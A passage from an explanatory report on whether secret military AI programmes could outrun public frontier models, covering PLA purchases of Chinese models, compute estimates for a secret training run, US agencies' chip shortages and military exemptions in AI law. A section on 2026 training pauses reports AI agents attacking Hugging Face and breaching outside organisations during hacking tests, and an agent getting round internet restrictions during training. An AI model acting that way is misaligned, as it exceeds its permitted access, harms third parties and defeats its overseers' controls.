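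The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, several times, most recently in August. Their discussions there are not public and could have been about buying a standard product or building something secret. The committees' Republican chairmen are campaigning for tighter limits on Chinese models in the United States, so they have a reason to stress the more alarming explanation.

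China's military researchers have also used American open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. They had described the chatbot in a published paper. Meta said any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw them.

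Chinese military experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praise it for making advanced reasoning possible on less powerful Chinese chips. The Jamestown Foundation found that others are more doubtful. Experts at an army academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small unmanned vehicles and found that its V3 model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as over-aggressive choices of target. Other analysts worried that open-source components could expose code or leak data. These efforts to adapt a civilian product suggest but don't prove that the Chinese military has no better model of its own. The Pentagon's choice of suppliers is similar evidence about the US military.

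The PLA also tries to buy American chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are subject to US export controls, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen H100s can run or fine-tune a modest model but are far too few to train a frontier one. McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware from 2023 to 2026, but they say they can't estimate from the documents how much of it the PLA uses.

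Some researchers conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories would also slow the PLA because, to their knowledge, those laboratories and not the government develop the country's most capable models. If they are right, this casts doubt on the second premise of the argument from secret military AI, that armed forces would carry on if civilians held back, at least for advanced language models in China.

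McFaul and Bresnick argued for restricting China's access to American chips, however, not for an American slowdown. If only American companies held back, DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep improving their models and the PLA could keep adopting them. The Chinese companies might improve more slowly with fewer new American models to copy from, but a slowdown that included them would affect the PLA much more directly.

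### The Pentagon's assessment

In its latest annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, from December 2025, the Pentagon said that Beijing has been catching up with the United States in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). "Catching up" implies that China was still behind.

The Pentagon's analysts can draw on classified intelligence, so their judgement carries some weight that a study of public notices lacks. But readers cannot check the intelligence, and the Pentagon might leave out a discovery to protect its sources. The report also covers developments only up to the start of 2025, as The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) points out, so it misses most of the PLA's known interest in DeepSeek.

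### Is China's leadership racing for AGI?

An army can buy a great deal of AI without its government trying to build AGI, so the purchasing notices are weak evidence of what China's leaders are aiming for. Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China does not talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

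They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that some of these people may sincerely believe in the race while others may be exaggerating the threat.

The lack of visible secrecy is weak evidence on its own, but the openness of Chinese companies is better. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot let anyone, including their American competitors, download advanced models. A government would have a strong reason to stop this if it were convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world. It might still tolerate open models for a while if it thought sharing them helped a country in second place catch up.

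The PLA's buying habits are also consistent with Rendall and colleagues' view. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, a Foreign Affairs essay by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul describes a military that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on incremental gains. But China's leaders may have different priorities from the PLA's.

An official statement gives the opposite view some support. After a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as today's chatbots, so it is unclear which the leaders meant.

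Chinese executives have been clearer. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a beginning and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report headed "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". China's leaders also take a close interest in the country's AI companies. Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a symposium in February 2025.

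Since the state can take over whatever these companies build, Beijing could race without announcing a programme. But that is not evidence that Xi has decided to do so, and the government may not share the companies' ambitions.

Public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, but there is no public sign that the leadership has organised a crash programme to get there first. This view would be worth revising if Beijing stopped its companies from releasing their best models, gave most of the country's scarce advanced chips to one project, or moved leading researchers into closed institutes. Getting this wrong could be harmful because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, China may start to race if it comes to believe that a race is on.

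### Other states and the kinds of evidence

There is much less public evidence about other countries. +972 Magazine mentions that British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models but gives no source or details. That is not enough evidence to put Britain in the same category as Israel.

The table sets out the main cases. "Bought" includes paying a contractor to build a tool around an existing model.

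| State | Programme | Kind of evidence | Built, fine-tuned or bought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Unit 8200's model for spoken Arabic | Three unnamed security sources, a public lecture by the project's self-described lead, and a named company executive (+972 Magazine) | Built by the unit with help from civilian reservists; unclear whether it started from an existing model |
| Israel | Use of OpenAI's model through Microsoft Azure | Investigative reporting (+972 Magazine) | Bought |
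| China | DeepSeek and Qwen in translation, cyber training and control of unmanned vehicles | PLA purchasing notices (McFaul and Bresnick; Jamestown Foundation) and a congressional report | Mostly bought, as tools built around existing models; extent of actual use unknown |
| China | ChatBIT | A research paper, reported by Reuters | Fine-tuned from Meta's Llama |
| China | A secret state programme to build AGI | Inference from official language, company statements and the state's power over companies | No public evidence that it exists |
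| United Kingdom | Intelligence agencies' own language models | One statement without a source (+972 Magazine) | Reportedly built; no details |

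## Could a secret programme be ahead of the public frontier?

A secret programme could easily be ahead of public models at a narrow military task. An agency that receives a company's model before its release is also ahead until the company releases it. It is much less likely that any government has secretly trained a model that is better overall than the best public ones, because that would take an industrial-scale data centre, and companies own the largest known ones.

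### What a frontier training run needs

The largest training run with a public estimate was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From this figure, we can roughly calculate how many chips and how much electricity a secret run of the same size would need.

xAI's Colossus supercomputer had 200,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s, in March 2025. Their combined theoretical peak was 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, or 10¹⁵ per chip. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so Pilz and colleagues assume that developers get about 40% of the peak. That leaves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip therefore performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing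 5 × 10²⁶ by this number gives about 145,000 chips.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI roughly doubles this, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, to cover other hardware such as network switches. A system of 145,000 chips would therefore need about 200 megawatts, or about 240 with cooling and power conversion. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. At the same cost per chip, the 145,000 chips and their equipment would cost about $5 billion.

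The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chips | Power without cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| The run lasts 200 days | 72,000 | 100 MW |
| The run lasts a year | 40,000 | 55 MW |
| Each chip does 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second | 103,000 | 145 MW |
| A better method needs a tenth of the computing | 14,500 | 20 MW |
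| The run is five times larger | 720,000 | 1,000 MW |

The speed of 5.6 × 10¹⁴ comes from Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, compared with about 347 million in the basic calculation. Epoch warns that its figures for Grok 4 rest on xAI's often vague public statements. Newer chips also reduce the power needed. The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, so two years of progress at that rate would cut 200 megawatts to about 111.

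A secret laboratory willing to train for a year could therefore manage with 40,000 chips. But training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so its model might be out of date by the time it was ready. Companies may also have already exceeded the compute used to train Grok 4, which held the record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited Epoch's estimate. Companies often don't disclose the size of later runs.

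Secret laboratories would have one real advantage in having no customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to answer users and test ideas. An agency with few users could put nearly all its chips into one run, though it would still need chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

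### Who owns the chips

In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, governments and universities' share of the world's known AI computing fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The largest publicly owned system they knew of was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 22% of Colossus's performance. At 40% efficiency, El Capitan would need about eleven months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and its operators would have to drop all their other work.

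These shares are a poor guide to secret computing. Pilz and colleagues worked from public information and estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing. They think the data cover government systems better than private ones, because governments tend to be more open about their projects. That is reasonable for scientific supercomputers, but the data would miss an intelligence agency's cluster altogether.

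The private sites have since grown far beyond Colossus. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the capacity of the largest site it tracked in November 2026, Amazon and Anthropic's in New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. Each is more than four times the size in the basic calculation. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A company may also divide a site among many users.

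The gap looks similar when measured in chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. A secret programme with 145,000 would have about a twelfth of OpenAI's computing power.

Defenders of the argument can also use these numbers. The 145,000 chips are about 1% of the world's stock, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. If so, a determined government could perhaps gather that many through cloud companies without causing a visible shortage. That would be harder in China. Pilz and colleagues counted Chinese systems equivalent to 110,000 H100s in March 2025 and thought the true figure was five to ten times higher. A secret run on the scale of Grok 4's would have taken between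 an eighth and a quarter of the country's total.

### What US agencies have, and what they have asked for

The best evidence about US agencies' own computing points to a shortage. In May 2026 current and former officials told the New York Times that spy agencies lacked the chips to run the latest models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require liquid cooling and a lot of power. The classified cloud didn't have enough of these chips, so the CIA and the NSA had trouble even testing those versions. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to fix the shortage, subject to congressional approval, and had moved $800 million from other uses to get some of the computing sooner.

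The officials were anonymous, and a White House spokesman dismissed the "selectively sourced, unverified claims". Anyone seeking $9 billion also has a reason to claim there is a shortage. But the account fits the government's actions. To get round the shortage, the White House chief of staff let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos, which also runs on older chips, even though the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain threat.

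The army's plans suggest that the armed forces are short of computing too. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called a data centre planned for Fort Bliss in Texas the Pentagon's first "hyper-scale" one, but private firms would build and run it on army land and give the army access to computing in return (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). In November the army offered land at nine bases on long leases (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

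This could change within a few years. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in data centres secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence. Budget papers quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describe the department's current chips as "scattered clusters". If Congress approved the full request and half the money went on chips and related hardware, the Pentagon could buy two systems the size of Colossus, enough to train a model like Grok 4 in less than 100 days. The Energy Department also plans a system called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*.

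Congress may not fund the Pentagon's AI plans. McDougal (2026), in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, found that at least part of the AI Arsenal depends on a separate $350 billion package, which none of the bills that defence committees had released by August addressed. A smaller request, $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", depends entirely on that package, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, says the Iran war has drained the accounts that pay for most military AI software. He works for a company that sells such software, so he has an interest in making this claim.

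OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that global AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace continues, a government cluster that takes two years to build would need about ten times the capacity of today's largest site to match the record when it opens.

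### Why the Pentagon buys

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited the spending gap as the reason for buying from companies. In December 2025 he told reporters that four of them (Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google) were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, chips and research, and that "we're just catching up to that". *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) also reports that Michael was on a "recruiting binge" because the Pentagon's AI office had lost many senior leaders and technical staff in the administration's job cuts. A secret laboratory might recruit better than an ordinary office, but it would still be looking for people whom the companies pay very well. Unit 8200 struggled to build its Arabic model until the war brought in reservists from those companies.

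In September 2026 Michael told Vincent and other reporters a second reason, that nobody knows who will be ahead next month. He said it had been a mistake to rely on one model because that model might not have "kept up with the frontier". He was describing the frontier as something that companies create and the Pentagon buys. His job covers the department's research and engineering, so he would be a likely person to know of a secret programme this size.

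### How quickly the military gets new models

A Pentagon official said in August that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The official was anonymous and was answering the charge that the Pentagon is slow, and the report doesn't make clear whether the model went onto a classified network. Taken at face value, the claim means that the military can follow the public frontier very closely, but in this case it was still behind.

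Government staff who have access to a model may still be unable to make full use of it. Another anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours of work with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where staff couldn't build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the AI to their email. This is only one person's estimate, but it is consistent with what Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*: on classified networks, the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent.

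The Pentagon may receive a new model within days and still get less out of it than a civilian with a subscription. Security rules are much of the reason. Classified data centres must be physically separate from the internet, and companies can't quickly convert ordinary data centres to classified use. A secret programme to build a frontier model would face the same rules at a much larger scale.

### The precedent from cryptography

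Intelligence agencies have been years ahead of the public before. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote an internal paper arguing that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. The American academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, together with a method like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman worked out the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ didn't reveal its earlier work until 1997.

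The American case involved a longer lead. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by feeding it pairs of messages with small differences and tracking how the differences spread. They found that the Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher from the 1970s, resisted the attack surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained that IBM had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher to withstand it. IBM had then kept quiet about the attack after talking to the NSA, which also knew of it.

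These cases show that an agency can stay ahead of an academic field without outsiders being sure of it. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI because the discoveries required so few physical resources. Cocks later recalled working out his method in a single evening at home, without writing anything down. He needed no special equipment or suppliers, and a few colleagues could check his result on paper. GCHQ only had to stop a handful of people from talking. A 200-megawatt training run, by contrast, involves chip makers, builders and a power company, and outsiders can look for the site.

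In the early 1970s, few academics worked on cryptography, and GCHQ and the NSA employed many of the best specialists. In AI, the companies have both the specialists and the machines. GCHQ also gained less than one might expect from its lead in public-key cryptography, because it made little practical use of the idea. Academics and companies built it into everyday communications.

### How a secret programme could get round the problem

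The precedent applies most directly to a new algorithm. If a government researcher found a method that cut the computing needed for a frontier model to a tenth, 14,500 chips and 20 megawatts would be enough, and an agency could fit that into one ordinary data centre. Nobody can rule this out, but AI researchers usually have to confirm an idea by training models with it at increasing sizes, so a laboratory with few chips can test few ideas. The laboratory would also have to find something the companies had missed and keep it from them. Once a company had the same method, it could use it on ten or a hundred times as many chips.

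If AI systems could do AI research, a secret laboratory could replace scarce experts with copies of a model, which would also leave fewer people who might leak. It would need chips to run the copies and more chips to test their ideas. Unless the laboratory was already ahead, its first automated researcher would probably be a company's model. Advocates of a slowdown would face a problem if the companies stopped at that point and an agency continued with its copy. The agency's progress would depend on how much good ideas can make up for small experiments, which nobody yet knows.

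Stealing a model's weights would save a government the whole training run, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The government would then match the company as of the day of the theft, and would be ahead of the public if the company hadn't released the model yet. Copying a model by training on its answers, called distillation, is cheaper still. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that China was copying American models this way for a fraction of the price. He also put the US lead at six to twelve months, so by his account copying had kept China close but not ahead. Neither method yields anything new once the companies stop training better models.

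Early access is the only one of these routes that a government is known to have used to get ahead of the public. The NSA had Mythos while most people could not use it. By August, officials told the New York Times, the agency was using versions of the model "on an experimental basis" to test military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Early access may become routine. That month the administration told the largest AI companies that the government would review new models for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. If officials see every model before release, the public frontier will always be weeks or months behind what the state has seen.

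A government could also take over an AI company. It would then have the chips, the weights and any employees who agreed to stay, so the calculation above would no longer be an obstacle. For advocates of restraint, this is the most serious version of the resource problem, because a pause leaves the data centres standing, and a state could seize a paused laboratory and run it in secret. Washington has already intervened abruptly. In June it barred foreign citizens from using Mythos, including some of the engineers who had developed it, and lifted the ban two weeks later. But the seizure of a large AI company would be hard to hide, even if its later work was secret. It would also be a new political decision, which legislators and voters could fight over, rather than the continuation of a secret programme.

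### General and narrow leads

All of this concerns general-purpose models, but a narrow military system can be far smaller. By the same arithmetic, training a model with 1% of Grok 4's compute takes about 1,450 chips for 100 days and 2 megawatts of power. A narrow model's quality often depends on its data, and the armed forces have data that companies lack, such as decades of spy-satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted calls. Unit 8200's Arabic model may well have been better than any public model of its time at interpreting spoken Palestinian dialects, and worse at everything else.

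Secret leads of this kind probably exist in several countries. The Pentagon's spending plans favour such narrow systems. For fiscal year 2027 it requested about $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which develops drones and other uncrewed systems. That is nearly twice its request for the AI Arsenal.

Hacking is the field where it is hardest to tell a narrow lead from a general one. US agencies had spent heavily for years on AI for testing military networks. According to the New York Times, little of that work anticipated what Mythos could do, and a former official said that "panic set in" when the Pentagon found that it had just banned the company that made Mythos. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the model. On that evidence, a company's general model had overtaken the government's specialised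 tools in a field where the NSA has worked for decades.

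## Do civilian rules and pauses reach military AI?

Civilian AI laws almost always exclude the armed forces through national security exemptions. The slowdowns that AI companies announced or proposed in 2026 don't bind any army either, but they could still hold an army back if it gets its models from those companies.

### What the laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption, in Article 2(3), covers private contractors as well as defence ministries.

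The word "exclusively" matters for products with both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company sells the same AI system to hospitals and to an army. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the company has to comply because one of the purposes is civilian, but the army's own use stays outside the Act. A separate version built for the army alone is exempt, but it comes under the Act if the army later hands it to the police for ordinary law enforcement.

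The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and it requires the company behind the model to test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a ministry that trained a model for itself and never sold it would escape them even without the exemption. The Act sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

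The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, excludes "matters relating to national defence" under Article 3. Under the same article, each government can decide whether to apply the treaty to its national security activities, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

The United States has no general federal AI law. The White House budget office sets rules for how federal agencies use AI, but these rules exclude national security systems, such as networks for intelligence work or for commanding troops. In June 2026, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered officials to write a separate policy for those systems within 90 days and to make it resemble the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The Department of Homeland Security applies its AI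 rules to national security systems, but its chief AI officer can now waive any of those rules, including bans on particular uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of such risks excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect national security. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach to the same companies. States have little room to go further, because the US Constitution bars them from directly regulating federal operations. They can affect a military model only by regulating the company that makes it.

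China's 2023 measures on generative AI have a similar gap. They apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a system that the PLA uses only internally.

These exemptions support the argument from secret military AI in one respect, because if a parliament capped training and added the usual exemption, a military laboratory could lawfully continue where companies had to stop. But legislators can leave the exemption out. Even with the exemption, a cap would stop companies from training more powerful general-purpose models for the civilian market, the kind the Pentagon now uses.

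### The Pentagon's own rules

The best-known US rule on military AI is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. The revised version requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate levels". With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use.

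The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. When the revision came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also doesn't apply to cyber tools or unarmed systems, so it doesn't cover a model that hacks foreign networks or summarises intelligence for analysts, however capable the model is.

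In a June memorandum, Trump ordered a new version of the directive by 3 September 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what safeguards there would be if the revision sped up the fielding of weapons, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

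The rules used to be broader. President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, came with a framework that banned some uses of AI outright. For example, agencies could not remove people from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework also required risk checks for other high-impact uses. Trump rescinded both the memorandum and its accompanying guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls Biden's memorandum "outdated" and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

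Outside observers disagree about the replacement memorandum. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only pays lip service to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance". The memorandum's text partly supports both views. Trump ordered agencies to test their AI and make sure they can control it, and he forbade unlawful surveillance and censorship. But the surveillance rule mostly repeats existing law, and the memorandum's main instruction is to adopt AI faster. The public can't judge the whole policy because Trump also ordered a classified annex.

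The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, is mainly about speed too. It calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and, like Trump's memorandum, has a classified annex. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, notes that the strategy mentions "the AI arms race" as an established fact in a passage on computer architecture. The Pentagon also decided in January that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under that policy, the law and the Pentagon's own directives limit military use, and the supplier's terms no longer do.

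### Who can check compliance

A European regulator or an American journalist can't inspect a system on a classified network. That leaves the Pentagon itself, Congress and Congress's auditors at the GAO to check it.

On 14 October 2026 the GAO published a rare review of military AI projects. It surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included systems that identify targets or process surveillance. The auditors asked whether the projects followed the six principles for responsible AI that the department set out in a 2021 memo. Most teams had taken at least first steps. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

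Ten projects are a small sample, some of them were at an early stage, and the officials were describing their own work. Still, the report shows that auditors can get answers about military AI that the public can't. It also shows that the internal checks are weak. The Pentagon division that helps staff apply the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The principles are guidance, so officials can neglect them without breaking a rule.

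The reviews under Directive 3000.09 are harder to check from outside. DefenseScoop reported in June that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Members of Congress can write conditions into law, and a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. They can also demand classified briefings, but only about programmes they know exist.

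### The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training after an accident in July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause, already taken, in some of the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

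Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during tests. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI went further, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models after an agent got round internet restrictions during training, according to a Press Trust of India report, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, so the announcement, read literally, could have affected agents that OpenAI ran for any customer, including the government. The quoted wording doesn't mention military work, even to exempt it.

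No report has linked any of these pauses to a loss of military access. That isn't surprising, because pausing training delays the next model but leaves the current one running. The August pauses lasted only weeks, so they would have delayed the military's next upgrade by about that long at most. Trump's June memorandum would make it even harder for a company to extend a pause to models it has already delivered. It directs agencies to ensure that, without the government's approval, no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system the military depends on.

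Delaying a model's release may not hold back the state at all. The NSA, for example, used Mythos while it was unreleased. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump asked developers to give the government access to certain powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary.

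### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a more lasting slowdown. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He thinks delaying critical abilities by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend the time on alignment. He stressed that "pacing the frontier" (also the title of a public letter) does not mean halting training.

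His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with some way of checking that the other side complies.

His list of steps neither includes nor exempts military versions of models. In practice, the first step would partly cover them. Evaluators would watch the training of the general-purpose model on which a military version is based, but they would need security clearances to follow that version onto a classified network. They could also miss later changes, and Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic has made "custom models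 for national security customers".

The second step would slow several of the Pentagon's suppliers at once. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, so the plan depends on a government that is also a major customer. Only the third step could bind military laboratories, because it would be an agreement between states.

### Reactions from companies and from Beijing

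Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. The Indian Express reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported evaluators and "deliberate pacing" but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

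Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a product over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks a company should slow down if it believes its own systems are becoming uncontrollable, but he rejects predictions of an AI apocalypse as unscientific. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which built the Pentagon's Maven system, called the thinking behind such proposals "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age".

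These reactions matter for the military because some of the same companies supply it. Of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements for classified networks, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX have leaders who backed some form of pacing. Nvidia, which supplies its own family of models, does not. Supporting an essay is also much weaker than committing to train more slowly. The only specific promise came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which said they would let evaluators in.

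Beijing objected to the terms of the plan. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted three researchers with similar complaints. One, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while using restrictions on chips and models to slow the country down. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

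This is an objection to an unequal slowdown, and it leaves open whether China would accept an equal one. It also shows a difficulty in Amodei's plan. Chip restrictions are meant to preserve the American lead during a slowdown, which addresses Trump's worry about China, but they make the third step harder to reach.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and puts no limit on training or on what companies supply to the armed forces.

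The next day Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide drones and robotic systems across the US military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command doesn't exist yet. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the Pentagon is to prepare it by October 2027, and the command may need Congress to grant some of its powers over budgets and purchasing. Two months after the announcement, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the work, as Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

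This is good evidence that the slowdown debate hasn't held back the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, since most drones don't need them.

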